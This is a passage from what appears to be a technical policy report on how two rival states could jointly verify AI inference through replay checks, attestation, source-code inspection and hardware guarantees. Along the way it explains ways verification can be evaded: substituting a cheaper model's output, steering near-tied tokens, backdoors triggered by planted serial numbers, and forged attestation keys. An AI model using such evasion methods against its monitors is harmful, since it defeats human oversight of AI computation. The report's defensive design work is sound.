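| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, whole task | 61.5% longer | The same engine in normal mode | LMSYS |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% longer on average | SGLang in normal mode | LMSYS |
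| EigenAI's kernels, matrix multiplication only | 2 to 5% slower | cuBLAS | Alves and colleagues |
| LLM-42 | Slower only for requests that need determinism | Normal mode | *LLM-42* |
| ReproFuse | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast | LayerCast | Cooper and colleagues |
| Hawkeye | About ten times slower | Not stated | Cooper and colleagues |

The baselines differ too much to rank these results. ReproFuse, for example, looks fast only because it is compared with LayerCast, which is slow. But the overhead seems to be falling. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek described deterministic kernels for its V4 models. The kernels' output doesn't depend on batch size, and according to Cankaya, DeepSeek reported minimal overhead. A and B could probably tolerate even the 61.5% slowdown, since their facility is used to read inspection records and doesn't serve millions of customers.

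### Checks with a tolerance

Some checks accept small differences between the two runs' results, so the runs don't need identical chips or kernels. The best documented is TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues. Every 32 tokens, it compresses the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer into 258 bytes. To check an answer, a verifier runs the whole text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the numbers with the stored ones. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in scale, or if the digits of the others differ too much on average.

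Ong and colleagues chose these limits after measuring honest runs, in which at most 28 of the 128 numbers differed in scale across different GPUs and attention routines. At least 67 differed when they added hidden instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 when they substituted a different model. TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests. The researchers warn, however, that it may miss small changes to a prompt or a little extra training, and that it can barely distinguish 8-bit calculations from 16-bit ones.

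TOPLOC also doesn't check how the software chose each token. An operator can have a cheaper model write the answer, run the approved model over the finished text, and submit the approved model's numbers. State A could do the same with an answer it had written itself. To prevent this, the verifier has to check that the approved model would have chosen each token.

Even then, the verifier has to accept either token when two are nearly tied, because rounding in an honest run could have favoured either one. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million tokens from three small models and found that the two highest scores were less than 0.1 apart for about 1% of them (with only two candidates, a gap of 0.1 means probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%). Changing the type of GPU typically shifted this gap by about 0.06 in bf16, so a tolerance of 0.1 would be reasonable. But an answer with 5,000 tokens of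 reasoning would then contain about 50 places where an operator could pick either token. A could try different combinations until the reasoning ended in "no discrepancy", and every token would pass.

Higher precision reduces this freedom, but only requiring an exact match removes it. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of near ties that rounding could reverse fell roughly in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many opportunities.

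A tolerance can also produce false accusations. Ong and colleagues point out that a user could search for prompts that magnify rounding errors enough to make an honest run fail the check. Either state could submit the record of such a run and then complain about the facility.

### How many records to replay

A and B can estimate how often the facility reports false results by replaying a random sample. If a fraction p of the results is false, the chance that n random replays all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

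1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If all n replays match, A and B can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the value of p that would have escaped detection only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large samples, this is about 3/n.

| Replays, all matching | Upper limit on the rate of false results (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

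The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 typical requests to a large model each day would take about three server processors, or at least 30 processors if they had to imitate a GPU's rounding.

The formula only works if the facility commits to its results, for example by publishing their hashes, before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise the facility could correct the records it knew someone would check. The draw must also be unpredictable to both states, and replaying a false result must always expose it.

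Sampling works well against an operator who falsifies a steady percentage of a large workload, but State A might need only one false verdict. If the facility has processed 100,000 records and one result is false, a random sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including it. A and B would do better to replay everything, although this would roughly double the computing.

Full replay would still miss a hidden trigger that nobody has used yet. Suppose an update contains a backdoor that responds to a serial number in a log that A plans to submit next year. None of the existing records contains that number, so every replay matches. B can correctly conclude that those results are sound, but it can't use the formula to judge next year's log, because A will choose that log deliberately. Once A submits it, a replay on the same stack will reproduce the false verdict exactly.

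### A second, independent stack

To catch A using the backdoor, B needs the computation replayed on software without it. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler for the same reason. The facility could run the model on NVIDIA GPUs with CUDA and again on Huawei's Ascend chips with CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. If a backdoor in NVIDIA's libraries changed the verdict, the Ascend run would give a different one. B would have to buy the Ascend chips from a country it trusts more than A. These chips could be slower, because they would only check finished answers.

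Two sound AI stacks usually produce slightly different numbers because of rounding, whereas two sound compilers should ultimately produce the same binary in Wheeler's test. There is little published evidence on how closely NVIDIA and Ascend chips agree. Fu and colleagues measured similar variation on both, but they compared each chip only with itself. Two chips can vary by the same amount around different results, so this is not evidence that they agree. Cooper and colleagues tested only NVIDIA GPUs and call agreement between manufacturers an open problem, though their method should in principle work on any chip that follows the same rounding standard.

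Until someone solves that problem, a check on Ascend would have to tolerate small numerical differences. Comparing answers generated separately would be nearly useless, since even two NVIDIA chips often produce different ones. The Ascend chips should instead process the answer generated by the NVIDIA GPUs and compute their own score for each token. This would expose clear disagreements about a token, but someone could still manipulate the choice between tokens with nearly equal scores.

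Cankaya's program for ordinary processors may be closer to a true second compiler. It uses none of NVIDIA's software when it runs, yet its output should match an honest NVIDIA GPU's bit for bit. B could write its own version, compile it with its own tools and replay each record at the facility before the verdict counted. The main obstacles are the program's slowness and the work of extending it to a large model.

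Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, offer a faster but less independent option. They worked out the order of additions in cuBLAS without its source code and wrote readable kernels that matched its output bit for bit in all their tests on three types of NVIDIA GPU, except where they found a bug in cuBLAS. B could use these kernels to check cuBLAS, though they still depend on NVIDIA's driver and on the NVIDIA program that produces the GPU's machine code.

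None of these options helps if both stacks share the malicious component. A backdoor in PyTorch or a decompression library could affect both, as could a backdoor in the model weights that works on every platform.

### Whether replay requires a frozen stack

In an online discussion of treaty verification in 2026, a critic called exact replay a much bigger demand than its supporters admit. The framework, the libraries, the links between GPUs and every custom kernel must all be deterministic, and a single exception breaks the replay. Some operations have no deterministic version, and customers can't fix closed code. Any new version may change the results without warning. The critic concluded that operators must either freeze the whole stack or revalidate it forever, and that the burden would drive serious work onto unmonitored computers.

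Cankaya replied that inference is already normally deterministic, meaning that the same set-up gives the same results. Common serving engines do this without special settings unless they use atomic addition. Commercial incentives also favour determinism because it makes training more stable, and DeepSeek built it into V4 for its own reasons.

The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, which is harder to replay. Training calculates how to adjust each weight as well as the model's output, and Cankaya notes that some kernels for this extra work use atomic addition. The GPUs also have to combine their results, which adds another sum whose order matters. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so replaying step 50,000 requires a saved copy of the model from shortly before it.

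These difficulties can be overcome. LMSYS reports that two training runs of a model with 8 billion parameters gave identical curves after the developers switched to an older attention routine and fixed the way the GPUs combined their results. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek gives each processing unit in the GPU its own buffer and adds the buffers in a fixed order. But replaying part of a large training run still takes a lot of hardware, so spot checks are much less attractive for training than for inference.

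Cankaya's argument is stronger for A and B's everyday operation, because they run one model with fixed weights in one building, and the only training they might need to replay is a short round of fine-tuning before they approve the weights. The critic is still right about updates, because Cankaya's determinism holds only while the software versions stay the same. The critic also warned that a cheat could hide among a checker's false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. Exact replay addresses this well for a fixed stack, where false alarms should be rare, but less well on the day of an update.

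### Old records on a new stack

An update doesn't always change the arithmetic. Cankaya compared CUDA 12.8 with 12.9 on A100s and got identical bits in all 29 layers sampled. NVIDIA's release notes had listed no relevant changes for that chip. But the numbers inside the model shifted by 1 to 5% between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1.

A and B can therefore require an exact match for any update that should not affect the model's arithmetic, such as a fix to the code that opens files. They would replay all their stored records on the new stack, and A could no longer blame a changed verdict on rounding. Driver updates need extra care because, as Yang and colleagues explain, the driver generates machine code for the GPU when it loads a program that doesn't include it, and a new driver may generate different code. A and B can avoid this by storing the finished machine code with the program.

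They can also reduce the number of updates that change the arithmetic by using their own fixed-order kernels instead of cuBLAS. When such a kernel is recompiled, a tool by Yang and colleagues can compare the two compiled versions and look for a proof that they always give the same bits. It sometimes finds no proof for kernels that are equivalent, but it is designed never to report different kernels as equivalent. The tool works on NVIDIA's intermediate code, so it would miss a change introduced when NVIDIA's software turns that code into machine code.

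Some updates will still change the arithmetic, for example when a library replaces a faulty routine. A and B then need behavioural regression tests, which compare what the model did before and after an update. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) recommend such tests for language models in general. The facility could run its stored records through the old and updated stacks and list every verdict that changed.

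Rounding should turn a flag into a pass about as often as it turns a pass into a flag. Suppose that 20 verdicts on A's records change and 18 of them become passes. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to A in only about one in 5,000 such updates. This wouldn't prove that A had cheated, since an accidental bug could also be the cause, but B would have good reason to reject the update until someone found the cause.

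If both states accept the update, results from the new stack become the reference for later replays. The states should keep the old stack on a machine with no network connection, because they can settle a dispute about an earlier verdict only by replaying the computation on the software that produced that verdict.

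## Closed GPU software and inspection by suspicious states

Replaying old records shows how an updated stack handles those records. To find out what else the new software can do, B has to inspect its code, but GPU makers publish much of the software closest to the chip only as binaries.

### What NVIDIA publishes

On the host computer, a GPU driver consists of kernel modules, which run with the operating system's full privileges, and user-space libraries, which run in the same process as the AI framework. NVIDIA released the source code of its Linux kernel modules in May 2022, under licences that let anyone modify and rebuild them. GPUs from its Blackwell generation onwards work only with this open version, according to NVIDIA's driver notes. Most of the other software is still closed:

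| Part | Source published? | What B can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Yes | Read the source, rebuild the modules and run its own copy |
| User-space driver, such as libcuda | No | Compare hashes with A, study the machine code and test the results |
| Math and communication libraries | NCCL yes, cuBLAS and cuDNN no | Rebuild NCCL; replace some closed routines with its own |
| Firmware | No | Compare hashes and study the machine code, but not replace it |
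| Start-up code built into the chip | No | Very little, because the code is part of the silicon |

The open modules contain only part of the driver. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) points out that NVIDIA puts many functions that AMD and Intel keep in the Linux kernel into a large binary that runs on the GPU System Processor, a controller inside the GPU. NVIDIA confirms that the open modules can't work without this binary. In *Open Source?* (2025), cypherpunks2, an anonymous commenter on the Linux news site LWN, saw no sign that NVIDIA would consider opening the user-space libraries either.

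Those libraries are the same whichever kernel modules the customer installs. Once a module has set up a channel to the GPU, the libraries can send commands through it directly, so B can't monitor the commands just by adding a log to the kernel module and rebuilding it.

NVIDIA also signs its firmware, and the GPU rejects critical firmware without a valid signature. About ten years ago, the volunteers behind Nouveau, an independent driver for NVIDIA chips, could not run newer cards at full speed because they had no signed firmware to control the clock. In the shared facility, the signature would protect A by stopping B from installing altered firmware. It would also stop B from running firmware it had built itself, even from source supplied by A's company. B could still compare its own build with the official file after removing the signature, as one outsider did with the Apple versions of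 Go.

The open parts of Huawei's software for its Ascend chips differ from those of NVIDIA's software. Huawei's MindSpore framework has been open source since 2020, and the adapter that lets PyTorch use the chips is also open source. In 2025, Huawei promised to publish most of CANN by the end of the year. It promised only open interfaces for the compiler, and the announcement did not cover the chips' firmware. An outsider may therefore be able to read more of Huawei's math code than of NVIDIA's. But if B used Ascend chips to check the facility's results, A would have the same difficulty with their firmware that B has with NVIDIA's.

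### Attestation

A and B could have each GPU report which firmware it is running. In this technique, called attestation, the chip signs a statement about its software:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, its built-in code computes hashes of the firmware and settings.
3. An inspector sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
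4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can do this through a feature called Confidential Computing. It helps against an operating system that falsely displays the expected hash while the GPU runs something else, because the operating system doesn't have the key. But a GPU's statement covers only its own firmware and settings. For libcuda and the framework, A and B would need a similar statement from the main processor, which usually comes from another manufacturer.

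The main weakness of attestation for B is that it moves trust from the software to the manufacturer's keys. The company in state A designed the code that computes the hashes. Whoever controls the company's certificates can also certify a key that isn't in any genuine chip and use it to sign any statement. A's government could order the company to do this. Even a truthful statement shows only that the GPU is running the official firmware, which may contain the backdoor.

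Attestation would therefore protect A much better than B. If B's staff replaced the firmware, A could find out, but B would learn little about firmware that A's company had altered and signed. Even an honest manufacturer can lose control of its keys. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from current processors and used them to forge statements, in an attack they called TEE.fail. Staff from both states would have physical access to the facility's machines.

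### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and it demanded an explanation and supporting documents. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed NVIDIA to resume sales of the chip in China.

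The regulator based its public case on statements by Americans. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. The regulator also said that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It did not name the experts and does not seem to have published any technical evidence.

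NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and in August it argued its case in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post calls built-in controls a gift to hackers and cites the Clipper chip. The US government introduced that encryption chip in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it. This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it can't show that nobody has built one. A Chinese official could also take the Clipper chip as proof that Washington has wanted such access before. The post recommends independent validation in general terms but does not offer to let anyone inspect the H20's firmware.

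Chinese state media soon called the H20 unsafe and said buyers could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. As of December 2026, the regulator seems to have published no findings.

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would consider licences to sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). According to reports the next day, Chinese customs had orders to keep the chip out (summarised in All About Industries' *H200 in China*). China then licensed purchases by leading Chinese firms, but a US security review held up the exports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026). Both governments also had commercial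 and strategic reasons for their decisions, so these decisions are poor evidence about whether the H20 has a backdoor.

To support its denial, NVIDIA would have had to give Chinese engineers the firmware's source code and a way to check that the binary was built from it. Even then, the engineers would have had to trust the chip hardware. Huawei once accepted a similar inspection of its telecoms equipment in Britain.

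### Huawei's source code in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre and, according to Verdict, paid for it. But its staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its programme of work. From 2014, an Oversight Board published annual reports. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The centre employed 39 people at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021).

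The centre had the source code, but it also had to show that this was the source of the equipment in British networks. It aimed for what it called binary equivalence. The centre's own build did not have to be identical to Huawei's release, but inspectors had to be able to explain any differences. This proved extremely slow:

| Year | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt fails because Huawei's headquarters has sent only part of the source code |
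| 2016 | Huawei promises the full source code and build environments |
| 2018 | One product has a repeatable build, but no British operator can install that version; tests of further products expose faults in Huawei's build process |
| 2019 | The centre has verified eight product builds |
| 2020 | Eight product builds meet the standard, and Huawei promises to extend it to all official releases for British networks from December |

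The failure in 2011 had an innocent explanation. Staff in China had picked out only the code for the features that British operators had bought. But inspectors who read a selection of the source code and never try to build it can easily overlook missing code.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report explained why the later attempts were difficult. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of support and gave different outputs for the same source code. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. The NCSC concluded that Huawei should redesign the whole process, and that until then nobody could be confident that the source code in Banbury matched the binaries in use.

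The eight successful builds show that a determined supplier and a small team of inspectors can match source to binary for very complicated equipment. However, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) described them as the result of a bespoke project and doubted that Huawei could sustain it. This is a reason for A and B to require reproducible builds before they choose a supplier. They would have only one facility to inspect, whereas the centre had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because four British operators used different ones.

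### Old components and faulty fixes

The NCSC stressed that source and binary can match without either being secure. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, many of them from old or badly managed components.

In one version of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, inspectors found 70 complete and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The complete copies came from four different releases. A later version had only six complete and 17 partial copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

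Inspectors also found misleading names in the source code. Huawei's rules required programmers to replace certain memory functions with safer ones that check the size of the data. In some places, programmers had instead defined a function with "SAFE" in its name that just called the unsafe one. A reviewer who saw only the call would have thought the code followed the rules. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice, and a saboteur could use the same trick.

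Many of the products also ran an old operating system from another supplier, in which a flaw in one program could expose everything else on the same circuit board. The NCSC and the operators demanded a replacement in 2018. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35% during 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25%. Engineers often had to visit the equipment, so A and B could make such changes much faster in a single building. But Huawei took 18 months to begin the work after the NCSC identified the problem.

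In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband lines. Huawei delivered an urgent patch on time, but it added a command that turned off other security checks. The NCSC blamed poor engineering. If A's company delivered such a patch to the facility during an emergency, B would have good reason to suspect sabotage and no easy way to prove it.

By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed the flaws in the broadband equipment and all the vulnerabilities that the centre had reported that year. But the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software during the year.

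The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects it reported in 2019 and 2020. That judgement can't settle whether Huawei's equipment contained a deliberate backdoor. The code had hundreds of accidental flaws, so a state might not need a backdoor, and inspectors would find it very hard to identify a planted flaw among them.

The flaws that the inspectors found were also valuable to spies. The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. In 2019, it delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw of national significance so that Britain could protect itself first. A would worry that B's inspectors might keep a flaw in the GPU driver secret and use it elsewhere, since A's own data centres run the same driver. The treaty would need a deadline for reporting flaws, but A could not easily tell whether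 B had met it.

### How the British arrangement weakened

Decisions outside the centre's control eventually undermined its work. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The listing also covered the centre, which was part of Huawei, and the centre had trouble getting tools and equipment. It moved to a separate company in November 2020. Huawei also began to replace American components, so inspectors had to study new hardware. The NCSC at first considered these changes manageable, but after the US tightened its rules in May 2020, it feared it could no longer give enough assurance about some products.

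In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks. The government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) made this a legal requirement, with a deadline at the end of 2027. Tarre (2026) reported in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* that the work was still under way in January 2026. One reason ministers gave in the *Final Huawei Designation Notice* was that Huawei was controlled from China, which they accused of cyberattacks on Britain. Clean source code could not have resolved that concern, because Huawei could still have sent a malicious update later.

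City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had not published the board's findings since 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government had since ended the board's work. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Huawei kept its promise to extend binary equivalence to all its releases.

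### Kaspersky's and Microsoft's centres

Other companies let governments inspect source code, but mostly during visits. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened its first Transparency Center in Zurich in 2018, a year after the United States ordered federal agencies to remove its products. It has since opened others in several countries. Visitors can read source code, examine updates, and compile the software to compare the result with the published version.

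Microsoft has shown governments the source code of Windows since 2003, under its Government Security Program. It later opened transparency centres in the United States, Belgium, Singapore, China and Brazil. Government experts can study the code there on computers that Microsoft controls, but they can't take the code with them.

The centre in Banbury could go deeper than either because it had permanent staff who built their own tools and examined the same products year after year. A visitor with a few days can follow up a particular suspicion, but can't read tens of millions of lines of code. For the facility, B would need a permanent team with its own copy of the source, on machines that B supplied and A allowed into the building.

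Neither company's openness ended political suspicion. In 2024 the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software, mainly because Russia could compel the company to cooperate. Antivirus programs receive updates many times a day, so even a perfect inspection is soon out of date. China joined Microsoft's program in 2003 and later got a transparency centre in Beijing, but it has still pressed its agencies to replace Windows with Chinese systems. Source access seems to work best for customers who have already decided to buy and want to understand the risks.

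### Warhead detectors and a processor from 1975

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem with electronics. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, an inspector has to measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, an instrument that keeps the measurement inside and shows only a green or a red light. The host has to be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the light is accurate. But an instrument supplied by the host may always show green, and one supplied by the inspector may secretly record the measurement.

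The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked together on such instruments from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. Their engineers knew how to detect plutonium but found it much harder to build electronics that both sides could trust. No treaty has yet brought an information barrier into routine use.

One approach is to agree on a design, build several copies and choose among them at random. Suppose that the host builds ten. The inspector picks one to measure the warhead and three others to take home and dismantle. The host never returns the copy that has been near the warhead, because it may hold secrets. The host's best chance of cheating is to tamper with two copies. The inspector then uses a tampered copy, and dismantles only honest ones, with probability

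2/10 × (8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7) = 2/15,

or about 13%. The chance that the inspector dismantles at least one tampered copy is 53%. This is the same idea as opening all but one of the scrambled programs in Aumann and Lindell's protocol.

The method works only if the inspector can recognise a tampered copy, which is very hard with a modern chip. For this reason, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented a prototype in 2019 based on the 6502, a processor from 1975 that Apple used in the Apple II. It has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and traced its whole circuit, so inspectors can compare a sample with those records.

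The chip's age is another reason to trust it, as with Wheeler's old compilers, because its designers could hardly have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later. Someone could still sell the inspectors a modern copy in an old package, but the inspectors could check for this by opening a few chips from each batch.

### Why this is hard to copy for a GPU

NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, more than 20 million times as many as the 6502. B could choose some of the facility's GPUs at random and take them home to dismantle. But it has no practical way to check billions of tiny transistors, and it would need a trustworthy design to compare them with. Random selection would also miss a backdoor in the firmware, because every GPU loads the same file.

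The old processor is fast enough for a warhead detector, which only has to count radiation and compare the result with a reference, but it is far too slow to run a language model. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion multiplications per token. If a 6502 runs at a million cycles per second and needs 100 cycles for each multiplication, it would take more than nine days to produce one token. It also couldn't hold the model's weights in its memory.

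The detector's software can stay the same for as long as the treaty lasts. It reads one kind of signal and has no network connection, so there is little reason to patch it. By contrast, the facility's GPUs need a driver with millions of lines of code, and that driver will require security fixes. The detector's output is also only one light, whereas a language model writes pages of text in which someone could hide stolen information.

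B could use part of the idea by buying ordinary companies' used GPUs that were made before anyone proposed the treaty. These would protect B less than a processor from 1975, because governments already had reasons to want hidden access to AI chips in the 2020s. They also wouldn't protect B from the next firmware update, which the manufacturer would write knowing where B intended to install it.

A simple processor could still do small jobs in the facility, such as comparing two hashes and turning on a light if they match. For the model's computation, A and B would do better with designs that don't require a chip both sides trust.

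## How two rivals could approve an update

A and B could handle updates in four broad ways. They could freeze the stack, shrink it until both sides can inspect it, build hardware that both trust, or let each side check the results on equipment that only that side trusts.

Freezing all the software would leave every security flaw unpatched, so A and B could freeze only the code that does the model's arithmetic. If they keep this compiled GPU code separate from the code that opens files, most security fixes should leave the model's answers bit-for-bit identical.

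Shrinking the stack makes every later update easier to review. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that a machine shared by two parties with secrets needs an operating system without support for a keyboard, screen or remote login. The equipment that checks a processor's work can be smaller still. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites TrustGuard, a prototype circuit that repeats a processor's arithmetic before letting any result out and whose design takes only 3,543 lines of code. But the math libraries and GPU driver will stay large.

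### Hardware that both sides trust

Baker and colleagues make the best case for trusted hardware. A security feature inside an AI chip can monitor the chip's work directly, so it could eventually leave less room for error than any outside sensor. They would combine such features with five other layers of verification, including network monitoring and whistleblower programmes, so that verification would still work if one layer failed. The drawbacks they list are that the suppliers are untrusted and that states may have to replace the chips they already own. There is also no good way yet to check a scan of a finished chip against its design.

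Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip to report on or restrict what the chip does. They see several ways to make one that rivals would accept:

- **Adapt an existing security chip.** This is quickest, but commercial designers are in a hurry and plan for weaker attackers. A review might also miss a subtle weakness, such as those that people have suspected the US National Security Agency of putting into two encryption standards.
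- **Design a new chip together.** Each side has to justify every choice, which makes it harder to slip in a weakness.
- **Use two chips, one from each side.** The device locks if their outputs differ. Both sides still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

They would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker doctored 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But A would need far fewer to corrupt one facility. With ten doctored devices, the chance is only 1%, so B would have to rely on the other safeguards, such as assigning devices to customers at random.

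*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop, and says that states can probably break into today's best enclosures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of the original idea, a chip with no bugs that nobody could tamper with, are probably infeasible in early versions. Trusted hardware would also need its own updates, and updates couldn't fix every fault. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that if someone breaks the cryptography built into a chip, the owner has to replace the chip.

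The low-trust draft recommends that researchers give mutually trusted processors a very low priority. It cites an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any components to the circuit. A very low priority seems right for A and B, who need something they can install within months.

### Separate equipment for each side

The draft describes how one state, the verifier, could check the data centres of another, the prover:

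1. Simple devices on the prover's network cables compute hashes of everything that enters or leaves the AI servers. The verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the data behind them.
3. The data goes into a sealed room in the prover's building. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Their hardware and software come from different suppliers.
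4. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and looks for violations.
5. The clusters' verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

Both sides need to trust only a few parts, which contain no electronics capable of computing and can be inspected under a microscope. The main one is a splitter, made by fusing two glass fibres so that light from one also enters the other. It gives each side an identical copy of every message.

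A rigged device could still hide information in the timing or colour of its light. The prover therefore converts each outgoing signal from light to electricity and back, and sends it on at a time the prover chooses. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that the prover hasn't altered the message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies the same idea to the link between a data centre and the outside world.

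Repeating the model's computation requires a fast processor, which neither side can fully inspect. The draft proposes splitting the job in two. A small controller, the "instructor", does only simple tasks such as comparing bits, so engineers can prove its logic correct. An ordinary AI processor, the "executor", does the arithmetic. The controller sends the executor the input but withholds the result that the prover reported, because an executor that had this result could return it without doing the computation. The controller then compares the executor's result with the prover's.

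This works only if the result is hard to guess. A dishonest executor could guess "no discrepancy" and usually be right, so the controller should compare the long lists of numbers inside the model.

B's executor also needs to run different software from the facility's main GPUs, because a backdoor in shared software could make both give the same false answer. A program like Cankaya's, which runs on ordinary processors, would work.

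The draft's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the whole system. The design also doesn't settle how a device should raise an alarm that the other side wants to silence. An alarm can itself leak a secret, since a device can send one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong result. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

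### The OpenMined demonstration

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested joint approval in a friendlier setting, with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied test questions. Each also provided a fake version that a researcher could use to write the evaluation code. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and an NVIDIA H100 in its Confidential Computing mode ran it on Microsoft's cloud. Writing, approving and running the code took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of machine time.

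The test involved no real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the test therefore missed its central goal. The test examined trust, ease of use and paperwork, and did not include an attacker. The participants relied on NVIDIA and Microsoft to confirm what the machine was running. Half an hour is enough time to read a short script, but not the framework and driver beneath it.

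The test also did not cover changes to the software after approval. OpenMined says such changes are one of the practical problems it has met, because organisations that work together often update their shared software at different times.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested one of its Gemini models with confidential questions, making this second test one that used real secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain that the principle behind the test is to combine attestation with reproducible builds. A single honest rebuilder can then expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

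The test fell short of this in several ways. Google's model used proprietary code that the evaluators could not fully inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds, because private signing keys were among the inputs. Google's own services signed and checked the machine's report. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, one of the evaluators, knowingly accepted these terms. An evaluator with a contract may do so, but state B could not accept them from a company in state A.

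In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks companies and regulators could use the 2024 approach at scale now, but he would not count on the underlying chips to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises the same doubt in its *Summary*.

### Signatures, logs and rollback

To install an update, A and B would first list everything that can affect the model's answers: the hash of every binary, the settings and the batch size. Both states would sign this list, and the facility would refuse to load anything else. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the approval logic for any number of parties. The device computes the hash of the update, counts the valid signatures from different authorised signers, and accepts the update if at least k of the n authorised signers have signed. For A and B, k and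 n would both be 2.

Some changes could need fewer signatures. A sensible rule for two rivals is that adding code always requires both signatures, but either rival alone can switch off a feature or pause the facility. Similarly, in the second Google test, the only special power of the party running the machine was to turn it off.

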